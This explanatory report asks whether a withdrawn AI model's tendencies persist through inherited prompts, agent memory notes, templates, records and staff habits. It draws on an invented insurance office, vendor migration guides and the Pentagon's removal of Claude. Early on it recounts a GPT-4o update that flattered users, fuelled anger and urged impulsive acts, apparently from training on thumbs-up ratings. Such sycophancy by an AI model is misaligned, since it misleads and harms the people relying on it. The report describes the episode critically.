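# Do organizational habits keep a model's influence alive after it is rolled back?

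## What a rollback removes and what it leaves in place

A rollback takes a deployed AI model out of use and returns its users to an earlier model, or to work without one. By then, an organization's staff have usually written prompts for the model, filed its output, and adjusted their rules and habits to it, and the rollback leaves all of this in place. Whether these leftovers prolong the withdrawn model's influence depends on the organization as well as the software.

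OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 reached hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Free users got the old version back before paid users, according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update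 after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI traced the sycophancy to training. It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced better training, new system prompts, more testing before release and more user control over the model's personality. All of these remedies concern the model and its settings. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, but OpenAI wrote nothing about the letters, plans and decisions they had already made with the withdrawn version's help. It noted that user memory, the store of facts that ChatGPT keeps about a person between conversations, can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it did not explain what happened to the memories saved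 while that version was in use.

Willison (2025), a programmer's blog entry on the second post, compares the post to a good outage postmortem, the review engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is apt, and it also explains the omission, because an outage is over once the old version runs again.

The GPT-4o episode is a poor test of lasting influence, though. The faulty version was in general use for less than a week, which is long enough for someone to act on bad advice but hardly long enough for an office to rebuild its procedures. An organization that has used a model for two years has had time to do that.

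### Ways of ending a model's use

A withdrawal is any end to a model's use in an organization, and a rollback is one kind. In a replacement, a different model, usually a newer one, takes over the same work. In a retirement, the owner or vendor permanently stops running the model, with or without a successor. In a ban, someone with authority, such as an employer or a regulator, forbids the use of a model that may still be running elsewhere. The kind of withdrawal affects what staff can use afterward. A replacement gives them a new model that may resemble the old one, while a ban may leave them with no model and a strong temptation to use the forbidden one on their phones.

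In an invented example, an insurance claims office used a model to read incoming claims and draft replies to claimants. The model drafted requests for extra documents too often, such as a plumber's report for a small leak when an experienced claims handler would have paid based on a photograph. Before the office used the model, it asked for extra documents on 20 of every 100 claims. With the model, it asked on 45. The managers withdrew the model after two years, and six months later the office was asking on 32.

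The model's frequent requests for paperwork are an example of a tendency, which in this report means a systematic feature of a model's output. A tendency could also be a bias, a recurring error, a style or a particular way of categorizing cases. A carrier is anything that can pass a tendency on after the model is withdrawn. To find the carriers in the claims office, we need to know where an organization retains information from its past.

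### Organizational memory and routines

Management scholars call this organizational memory. The standard definition, from Walsh and Ungson (1991), is "stored information from an organization's history" that bears on present decisions. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) lists the five "retention bins" in which Walsh and Ungson located it: individuals' recollections; culture, meaning shared ways of perceiving problems; transformations, or the logic by which the organization turns inputs into outputs; structure; and the physical workplace. In the claims office, the logic of transformation would be the steps that lead from a claim form to a payment.

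In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson pointed out that Walsh and Ungson's scheme leaves out an organization's own databases and paper files, a gap that matters a good deal for AI. They took the omission to be an oversight, and noted that Walsh and Ungson cited no empirical studies. Ackerman and Halverson's own study followed a personnel hotline at a Silicon Valley company for 18 months. In one call, an employee's vision insurer had no record of her coverage. Within the first few exchanges, the hotline agent had used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper, copying information from one to the next. Ackerman and Halverson concluded that the agent drew on many small memories and that no single large one existed. If claims offices work the same way, withdrawing a model clears one of these memories and leaves the rest as they were.

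Fiedler and Welpe provide rare quantitative evidence from a survey of 122 respondents at multi-unit firms in German-speaking Europe. Firms with more standardized procedures had more organizational memory, and codification, meaning writing knowledge down and storing it where others can use it, accounted for the entire link. A survey taken at one moment can't establish causation, but the result gives some reason to look first at the written carriers of a model's influence.

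Much of an organization's memory is unwritten and lies in routines, which are repeated patterns of action involving several people. The economists Nelson and Winter built a theory of the firm on this idea in 1982, and AcaWiki's summary, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, quotes their phrase that firms "remember by doing". In a claims office, a handler opens the claim, a colleague checks the file for missing evidence, and a third person releases the money. As long as they keep doing this, the office can still settle claims, even if nobody could write out the full procedure.

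Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, use "routine" more broadly, for forms, rules, conventions and technologies as well as the beliefs that support them. They observe that routines can survive considerable staff turnover, so a tendency could outlast everyone who worked with the model. They also observe that routines preserve the lessons of the past but not the history behind them. A handler who joins the claims office next year will learn that small leaks need a plumber's report, but not that the requirement began as a quirk of a model her managers have since discarded, so she will have no reason to question it.

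Generative AI may make this worse. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *Prompting The Past*, argue that such systems blend an organization's own details with generic scripts from their training data, leaving many records whose origins are unclear. People who cannot tell where a claim came from find it hard to contest or unlearn. The argument is theoretical and they offer no data for it, but it identifies a difficulty that was less acute with older office software, because a spreadsheet formula does not read like a colleague's considered opinion.

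An office may keep a routine it knows is second-rate because of what Levitt and March call a competency trap, in which people become so practiced at an inferior procedure that a better one, which they have hardly tried, never looks worth the switch. The reason may also be political. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric and colleagues, 2005), which Nelson and Winter co-wrote, returns to the pair's earlier idea that a working routine is also a truce between people whose interests conflict. Perhaps the fraud team always wanted more documents, the payments team always wanted fewer, and the model settled the argument. Going back to the old practice would reopen it. The paper also insists that a routine consists of what people actually do, whatever their managers intended, so by its definition announcing that the model is gone does not change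 a routine.

Routines can still change. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change*, challenged the view that routines only produce inertia. They separated two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they speak of "checking the file". The performative aspect is what particular people do when they carry out the routine on a given day. Scholars still disagree about what exactly the ostensive aspect is, and Feldman herself later changed her account of it. The two aspects can differ after a model is withdrawn. Everyone in the claims office might agree that the model's document checks have ended, while handlers keep sending the same requests. Or the official checklist might keep the model's demands while handlers waive them one by one, until the checklist is no longer enforced.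 In both cases, an investigator who read only the checklist would be wrong about what handlers do.

In the claims office, then, the possible carriers are these:

- Prompts and automated workflows. Staff wrote instructions such as "list all missing evidence" for the old model, and they paste them into its successor.
- Documents, code and records, among them letter templates, claim files that the model marked "incomplete", and a script that sorts new claims by that mark.
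- Decision rules, categories and thresholds. A manager who saw the model ask for plumber's reports again and again made the report compulsory above a certain sum.
- Habits of judgment. After thousands of the model's requests, a file without a receipt looks unfinished to the handlers.
- Habits of writing. Handlers compose letters in the model's phrases even when they compose them alone. If many of them do so, the result is homogenization, a growing similarity between texts or ideas that different people produce.

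An office depends on a model when it needs the model to do the work well, which is different from adopting the model's tendencies. A handler who has forgotten how to judge water damage from a photograph is dependent, but she has not necessarily adopted the model's tendency to favor paperwork.

### Residual influence as a comparison

The claims office asked for extra documents on 20 claims in 100 before the model and on 32 after it. The difference of 12 does not measure the model's lasting effect, because the office would have changed in those years anyway.

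Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, make this point about individual people. Someone who has worked with AI also practices, tires, forgets and learns from other sources, and so would the same person without AI. The right comparison is therefore between two histories at the same moment, one with the AI and one without it. Their framework is about the state of a human being, and to apply it to an organization is a further step. The step seems a reasonable one, since what has to be compared is simply conduct. Residual influence is then the difference between how an organization acts after withdrawal and how it would have acted had it never used the model:

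R(t) = U(t) − N(t)

Here t is the time since withdrawal, U(t) is the behavior of the organization that used the model and gave it up, and N(t) is how the same organization would have behaved if the model had never arrived. In a case like GPT-4o, users would then have stayed on the earlier version throughout, so they would still have had AI.

Suppose a wave of fraudulent storm claims would have pushed the office to 28 requests in 100 even without the model. Then the residual influence at six months is 32 − 28 = 4, a third of what the before-and-after comparison gave. Or suppose the whole industry had moved toward paying on photographs, and the office would have dropped to 15 without the model. Then the residual influence is 32 − 15 = 17, and the before-and-after comparison understates it.

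The same reasoning applies to fading. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues split any change in the contrast between two moments into two parts:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) = [U(t₂) − U(t₁)] − [N(t₂) − N(t₁)]

If the office still makes 32 requests a year later, but the spread of fraud would have raised the number to 32 by then even without the model, the residual influence has fallen from 4 to zero. This is true even though the staff have not unlearned the bad habit they picked up from the model.

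N(t) is hard to estimate because no one can observe a history that did not happen. In studies of individuals, researchers get around this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing the group averages. The closest these experiments come to a withdrawal is the unaided phase, in which people who earlier had AI help work without it. An insurer with forty branches could do something similar by giving the model to twenty randomly chosen branches. In practice, organizations choose whether to adopt a model, and those that do probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

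Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note. To show there is no meaningful difference, an investigator has to decide in advance how small a difference would count as negligible, and then test whether the data rule out anything larger.

### Other reasons why a pattern might persist

Suppose that the office really does go on asking for too many documents. The withdrawn model may still have nothing to do with it.

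A habit that remains after a rollback may predate the model. Models often learn from an organization's past decisions, so a model's tendency can be one the organization already had. Good records from before the model was introduced would settle whether the habit is older, and so would comparable branches that never had the model, because an old habit appears in both U(t) and N(t) and cancels out.

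A successor model may share the tendency if it is a close relative of the withdrawn model. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the April update, so the version it restored was not necessarily free of the problem. An easy test is to run the successor on a few hundred old claims, with fresh prompts, and count how often it requests more documents.

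Staff may also still be using the old model, with or without permission. In that case the model has not really been withdrawn, and what looks like a habit left over from it may just be continued use. People are unlikely to admit in interviews that they use a banned tool. Network logs and software accounts are better evidence, though they miss use on personal phones.

Lost skill is the hardest of the four to separate. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that poorer performance after a tool disappears does not by itself show that the tool changed anyone, because people may simply be missing a useful resource. If skill really has declined, that is an effect of having used the model, so it shows up in R(t) and comparing branches will not remove it. It may also look like the model's tendency, because a handler who no longer trusts her own judgment of water damage will ask for a plumber's report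 to be safe. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking which claims are affected. If the old model over-asked mainly on small leaks, a handler who has inherited its tendency will do the same, while one who has only lost confidence should ask for more on difficult claims of every kind. Experiments on inherited errors use much the same logic when they check whether people repeat the model's particular mistake.

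### Frimpong's "AI debris"

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) is the most direct statement of the view that withdrawn models leave something behind. The term covers the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that go on influencing decisions, legitimacy and capability after its active use ends. Frimpong argues that AI governance has concentrated on systems in operation and treated their shutdown as a technical matter. The paper proposes several mechanisms that keep the debris in place: staff retain the system's categories as informal best practice, its outputs enter the records as if they were facts, workflows adapt to it, people hold on to its justifications to avoid blame, and human judgment weakens through disuse.

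Frimpong distinguishes six types of debris and gives each a test question. The examples from the claims office are added here.

| Type of debris | Test question, in short | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, even those whom the system never affected? | New customers have heard that the insurer stalls |
| Accountability | Can the institution name someone who is responsible for putting things right? | No manager owns the backlog of delayed claims |
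| Capability | Could staff do the original task competently today, without the system? | Handlers can no longer judge damage from photographs |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | Old files still carry the mark "incomplete" |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist? | The claim form still has a box for the model's document list |
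| Equity | Do particular people still bear unresolved harm from past decisions? | Claimants who gave up over the paperwork were never paid |

The test questions are useful because an auditor could answer most of them from evidence, but the concept is much broader than residual influence as used here. Data debris and procedural debris are carriers, and capability debris is close to dependence. The remaining types mostly cover unrepaired damage that the system did while it was running. For example, an insurer could owe money to hundreds of former claimants and have a bad reputation even though its handlers had gone back completely to their old way of working.

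*AI Debris* is a conceptual paper with no new data, so its evidence comes from two cases. One is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool scored applicants from one to five stars based on patterns in a decade of past hiring, mostly of men, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon dropped the project when it could not reliably correct the bias. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody outside Amazon knows whether the tool had a lasting effect on how recruiters screened applicants, and calls any claim that it did an inference from mechanisms. Two of the rival explanations also apply strongly here, because the tool had learned its preference for men from Amazon's own earlier decisions, and a reduced version of it reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018.

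The other case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, counting dual nationality as a risk factor. Frimpong reports that the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families, that the cabinet resigned in January 2021, and that later that year fewer than half of the recognized victims had received redress. This is strong evidence of lasting harm, lost trust and unsettled responsibility, but it doesn't show that officials kept sorting families by the algorithm's categories after it was gone. The abstract of *AI Debris* nevertheless cites both cases as showing that such categories can persist. Frimpong also proposes a protocol for decommissioning AI systems, in which organizations would compare their written procedures from before and after a withdrawal. Neither Amazon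 nor the Dutch tax administration is known to have published such a comparison.

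## Prompts, agents and automated workflows built around the old model

A prompt is the easiest carrier to check because it is a piece of text, somebody in the organization usually has a copy, and anyone can run it on another model and see the output. It is also likely to survive a rollback unchanged, because the software that sends it needs only a new model name in its settings.

### The parts of a working prompt

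Prompts in daily use are seldom a single question. Staff add to them over months, usually after something has gone wrong. Suppose that by its second year the invented claims office was sending this text with every new claim:

> Read the attached claim and draft a reply to the claimant.
>
> You MUST check every attachment twice. ALWAYS list all missing evidence before you mention payment. Be concise.
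>
> A good reply looks like this: "Thank you for telling us about the leak under your sink. Before we can go further, please send a plumber's report, the receipt for the flooring and two more photographs."
>
> Finish with one line that reads either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE.

The prompt's opening line states the task and would work much the same way with any successor. But the old model may have influenced how staff defined that task. If it lost track of long files, staff may have split one job into three prompts, and a stronger successor will still do the job in three parts.

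The office added the next lines to correct the old model, which skipped attachments and rambled. A successor that already reads attachments carefully and writes short letters doesn't need them. If it follows them anyway, it will probably comb each file for gaps and send claimants a curt list. Its letters would then be too short rather than too long like the old model's. This still counts as residual influence, because an office that had never used the long-winded model would have had no reason to write "Be concise". An auditor who looked only for the old model's known tendencies would miss this influence.

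The quickest way to get a sample reply for a prompt is to paste in one of the old model's better answers, but this also brings in incidental features of that answer, such as the plumber's report for a small leak. Language models continue patterns in the text they receive, so a few examples in a prompt can teach them a task without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. The successor cannot distinguish the features the office wanted from those it merely failed to remove, so it will copy the polite opening and quite possibly the plumber's report as well. Sample answers are therefore probably the most direct way for a prompt to pass on a tendency, because they contain the behavior itself rather than a description of it.

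The office's script reads the last line to sort each claim into one of two queues, so deleting the line would break the script. The two permitted words also leave no way to answer "a receipt is missing, pay anyway", so a successor model writes INCOMPLETE even for a small claim it might otherwise settle with a photograph as evidence.

The office could measure how much the whole prompt matters by running the successor twice on the same few hundred old claims:

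prompt effect = request rate with the inherited prompt − request rate with a fresh prompt

Suppose the successor asks for extra documents on 38 claims in 100 with the inherited prompt and on 24 with a fresh one. The prompt then accounts for 14 of the 38. Removing only the sample reply might bring the 38 down to 28, and removing only the corrections might bring it down to 33. Those two drops total 15, more than the whole prompt's 14, because the parts of a prompt interact. Someone also has to write the fresh prompt, and a handler who has worked with the old one for two years may well rewrite most of it from memory.

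### Old instructions in newer models

The guides that AI companies publish for customers changing models are the best available record of how inherited prompts go wrong. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job and to treat the model as "a new model family to tune for, not a drop-in replacement". Developers spelled out every step for earlier models because those models needed more help to stay on track. According to the guide, the same steps can add noise and make GPT-5.5's answers mechanical. It also advises developers to keep words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules with no exceptions, whereas the claims office had used ALWAYS for something that calls for judgment.

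The GPT-5.5 guide also recommends moving the output format from the prompt to Structured Outputs, a feature that makes the software enforce the format. This should make the format more reliable, but the claims office's answers would still be limited to the same two words, which would now be in a settings file instead of the prompt.

GPT-5.6 writes more briefly than GPT-5.5 by default, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that old brevity instructions can sometimes make its responses too short. GPT-6.2 Astra is terser still, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* asks developers to revisit the instruction "Be concise". OpenAI evidently expected its customers' prompts to still contain an instruction that had corrected earlier models' wordiness.

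Anthropic has similarly cautioned that prompts written to push earlier models into using a tool could make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use it too often, and it recommended calmer wording. Its later *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes tests in which a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", which Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeyed, did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking first at medium effort or above. (Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a request.) Thinking counts toward the limit on a response's length, so a program that relied on the old line to fit a tight limit can run out of room before the model starts its answer.

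Old instructions can send work back to an older model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that telling the model to include its internal reasoning in its reply can trigger a refusal, because Anthropic screens for attempts to extract that reasoning, and that more requests then fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who once added "explain your thinking" to a prompt as a check could upgrade to Fable 5 and still get the earlier model's answers to some requests.

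Few of these warnings come with figures, but OpenAI gives some for GPT-5.6. In a sample of its own tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls the ranges directional and expects results to vary. The tests compared longer prompts with shorter ones, so they can't show how much of the gain came from removing instructions meant for an older model. Anthropic cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for its more advanced models, according to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Most customers have probably never reviewed their own prompts as carefully.

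Some prompts transfer between models without trouble. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that the model performs well on prompts written for Opus 4.8, and the Fable 5.2 guide calls the move from Fable 5.1 mostly drop-in. This is good for the developer, but not obviously for anyone worried about residual influence. Somebody will notice and rewrite a prompt that misfires, but one that transfers smoothly stays in use, along with the plumber's report in its sample reply.

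These guides come from vendors, who have a commercial interest in getting customers to upgrade and in blaming the old prompt when an upgrade disappoints. The guides focus on quality and cost, and none reports a test of whether a successor reproduces a particular bias or habit of the model before it. They also mostly describe moves to a newer model, while a rollback usually returns to an older one. A prompt trimmed for a strong new model may then lack instructions the older model needs, and the office could see a drop in quality that has little to do with either model's tendencies.

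Keeping old versions of prompts would help with a rollback. GitLab's *AI Model Migration Playbook*, last changed in June 2024, told engineers to put a change of default model behind a feature flag, a switch that turns new code on or off, because "We may need to quickly rollback the change." Several GitLab features had prompt files written specifically for Anthropic's models. The flag restores the old model's name, but it restores the old prompt wording only if engineers put their prompt edits behind it too.

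### Agent instructions, memory notes and stored reasoning

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. Agents need more written guidance than chatbots do, and much of it is in files that they read before starting work. These files include what Anthropic calls skills, which are instructions for particular kinds of task. In its Fable 5 guide, Anthropic finds that skills developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive and "can degrade output quality".

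Skill files work like long prompts, but the old model may have written them. Anthropic says Fable 5 is good at updating skills as it learns from a task. An organization that allows this ends up with standing instructions that no employee wrote and perhaps none has read, and it will give them to the next model.

An agent's memory can preserve even more of the old model's influence. Anthropic recommends giving Fable 5 a place to keep notes, with one lesson per file, covering both corrections and approaches that worked. It suggests starting by having the model review past sessions and write down the main lessons. In the claims office, an agent might store this: "Leak claims: ask for a plumber's report first. Confirmed: the last twelve such claims closed without dispute." Those claims would probably have closed without dispute on a photograph too, but the successor receives both the rule and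 the reason for it from the old model.

Anthropic also tells users to have the model delete notes that turn out to be wrong and record why each lesson mattered. Both are good precautions, and a note that gives its reason is easier to audit than a bare rule. However, some wrong notes are never found out. If the office always asks for the plumber's report, it never sees what happens without one, so no claim can show that the note is wrong. How strongly a successor follows its predecessor's notes in ordinary office work can still only be inferred. The office could easily test this directly by giving the successor the old notes for half of its cases and an empty folder for the other half.

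The programs around an agent also contain assumptions. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* argues that developers should retest these assumptions as the model becomes more capable. It mentions hard-coded filters, which pass on only part of a large table so that the model doesn't have to read all of it. A filter can preserve a tendency even if nothing in the prompt encourages it. For example, if the claims office's first model could not read photographs, a programmer might have stripped them out of every file. The successor could read photographs but would never receive any. With no other evidence of the damage, it would ask for a plumber's report.

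A rollback often removes the model's stored reasoning, which some systems keep between the steps of a conversation. On Anthropic's own interface, Fable 5.2 can read Fable 5.1's reasoning, but not vice versa. When a conversation moves back to the earlier model, the interface drops the newer model's reasoning. OpenAI's interface does something similar for GPT-6.2 after certain model changes, including downgrades, and OpenAI warns that answers may get worse as a result.

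When a different model takes over a conversation, the visible text stays. According to the Fable 5.2 guide, a move to Claude Opus 5.5, another of Anthropic's models, keeps the earlier text and the record of tool use but loses the reasoning behind them, so the second model sees the first one's conclusions without the reasons for them. Levitt and March's observation that routines preserve lessons but lose the history behind them fits this rather well. Starting a new conversation after a rollback is a simple, slightly wasteful remedy.

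### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, and they came back on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. Queries fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, but software that requested Fable 5 by its exact name stopped working until someone changed the name or access returned.

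For nineteen days, organizations that had just moved to a new model had to work with an earlier one. No deployer is known to have published an account of what it did with its prompts, or a comparison of its work before, during and after. The episode would have been a weak test anyway, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on June 9, only three days before the order, and most customers who went back to Opus 4.8 would still have had the prompts they had written for it.

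### The removal of Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon had much longer to build things around Claude. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the military's requirements for classified networks in late 2024, and Claude was long the only large language model publicly known to be running on them. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a defense contract worth $200 million. The Pentagon mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarize them and flag the relevant parts for analysts. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

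Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in a post on X. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates the formal designation to March 5, while a Reuters report in Air Force Times dates it to March 3. In a March 6 memo, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same period to stop using them on defense work. Davies would consider exemptions only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative.

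The deadline then slipped, according to a series of memos reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27. The March memo moved the date to September 2, and a nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved it to September 29. The Air Force did not issue its own order, less than a page long, until May 21. On July 9, its research laboratory asked contractors to list every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Even making the list was hard, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude.

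Maven, a platform made by the software company Palantir, was the system most entangled with Claude. The military uses it for intelligence analysis and for targeting weapons. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, from March 4, reports that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code. One of the two people behind the report expected Palantir to have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Claude answered Maven's requests and had also helped to build the prompts and workflows behind them. Replacing the model leaves those prompts and workflows in place until somebody rewrites them.

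A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. Developers resented losing agents they had built to search through large amounts of data. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for questions they used to put to Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran.

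Some of the delay came from the hope that Claude would return. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the change in the hope of a settlement, and contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly. This gave them a good reason to keep the old prompts and workflows. Claude had not returned by the autumn. A federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The case was still open in October, when Vincent (2026), writing for DefenseScoop, described a new brief in which former officials asked the court to reconsider.

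Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that "about 90% has transitioned" away from Anthropic and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) has the fullest report of his remarks. A month later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

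Both men had reasons to present the change as painless. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company sells the ability to switch between models. Michael also didn't make clear whether his 90% referred to systems, users or volume of work. His timing for Maven is hard to reconcile with the year or more that Saunders expected recertification to take, unless the certifiers worked much faster than usual or most of the old software stayed the same.

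A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models is simple. According to the magazine, the hard part is rewiring everything built around Claude afterward. A system can therefore count as "transitioned" while its prompts and workflows are still the ones developers built with Claude Code. Neither Michael nor Sankar is reported to have explained how much Palantir rewrote. If it did little beyond pointing the old prompts at a new model, that would explain the speed of the transition, but one of the main carriers of Claude's influence would have survived the withdrawal.

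The wording of the orders could allow prompts written for Claude to stay in use. The Air Force laboratory demanded the removal of "all products and services provided by Anthropic", and a prompt that a Palantir engineer or a military analyst wrote is neither. It is less clear whether the demand covers code that Claude wrote.

Operators who spend months with a model also learn its quirks, such as which prompts work badly and which answers need a second look, and they carry those habits over to its replacement. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to hand too much over to machines, told Scientific American in March that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the transition. According to the magazine, the danger was that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, and that power users, who had built the most customized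 workflows, would be the most exposed.

Analysts could miss more errors after switching to a more accurate model, as some invented figures show. Suppose the old model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 summaries, and 80 of them are of kinds that analysts have learned to expect. If analysts catch 90% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the others, they miss 8 familiar errors and 14 unfamiliar ones, or 22 in all. The replacement makes only 60 errors in every 1,000 summaries, but just 10 are of the familiar kinds. At the same catch rates, analysts miss 1 familiar error and 35 unfamiliar ones, or 36 in all.

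These were forecasts, and no one has reported testing them. The Pentagon could do so by planting errors of both kinds in practice summaries and recording which ones analysts find. The test would be worth repeating after a few months, because by then analysts will probably have learned the new model's quirks, as they learned Claude's.

The reporting shows that parts of the military depended on Claude, and that leaving it meant delay, lost productivity and, by the sources' estimates, costly rebuilding. In September, one official could still do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so it is weak evidence of the quality of the replacement models.

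None of this shows whether Claude's tendencies persisted in the military's decisions. Nobody has reported measuring that, and the public doesn't know which tendencies to look for. If Claude tended to rank certain kinds of intelligence report too high, for example, only people with access to the classified record could find out whether analysts still read those reports first.

The Pentagon is unusually well placed to test whether an inherited prompt is causing odd behavior, because it now runs models from xAI, OpenAI and Google where it once had only Claude. If all three show the same odd behavior with the inherited prompt but not with a new one, the prompt is the likely cause. The only comparison Michael offered in September was that Maven's users preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

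## Documents, code and records the model produced

A rollback stops a model from writing anything new, but everything it has already written stays where people saved it. In two years at the invented claims office, the old model might have drafted 50,000 letters, all of which remain on file after the managers withdraw it. Most no longer matter, because nobody rereads a letter about a claim that closed months ago. The few that people or software keep using still matter, and so do working code and database fields that feed into later decisions.

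The INCOMPLETE mark is one such field, and an example of what Frimpong calls data debris. A claimant whose first file got that mark makes a second claim a year later. The handler sees the mark, assumes the claimant submits careless paperwork, and asks for more documents. Nothing on the screen shows that a model set the mark, or that an experienced handler would have paid the first claim without fuss.

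### One template in the claims office

Suppose a handler likes one of the model's replies about a leak under a sink, which asks for a plumber's report, and saves it in a shared folder as "Leak, standard reply". Colleagues copy it. One softens the opening, another adds a line about mold, and after a few months the file's history lists three employees but not the model. AI-detection software might well miss it by then, and the staff who edited it reasonably think of it as theirs.

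After the managers withdraw the model, a claimant complains about paying a plumber $90 for a report on a $200 leak. The complaints officer looks up how the office has handled small leaks and finds 300 letters in which it asked for such a report. She can't see that they all came from a single draft, so she treats them as 300 separate judgments and rejects the complaint. Her decision, which a human wrote, also becomes a precedent.

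A year later, the office buys a new AI system that searches the files for similar cases before it drafts a reply. It finds the template and the complaints decision, and drafts a reply requesting a plumber's report. If the office tests the new model without access to the files, the test will not show this problem. The office therefore has to compare the model's replies with and without the files, just as it would with and without an inherited prompt.

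The office has to keep the old letters, because an insurer needs a record of what it told its customers. It could move them to an archive and take them out of the template folder and the search index. But someone would first have to work out which templates came from the model, and that may be impossible after three people have edited them.

### Copied text before generative AI

Hospitals and law firms had the same problem long before generative AI, and researchers have measured it there. These cases are analogies, since people wrote the original text, but the copying works in much the same way.

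*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed about 104 million clinical notes on nearly two million patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Just over half the words (50.1%) repeated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. A different author had written 45.9% of the repeated text. This figure is the most relevant here because text that passes from one person to another can outlast the habits of whoever wrote it. Much of this copying is harmless, such as repeating a patient's penicillin allergy. The study measured duplication, so it can't show how often a copied statement was no longer true.

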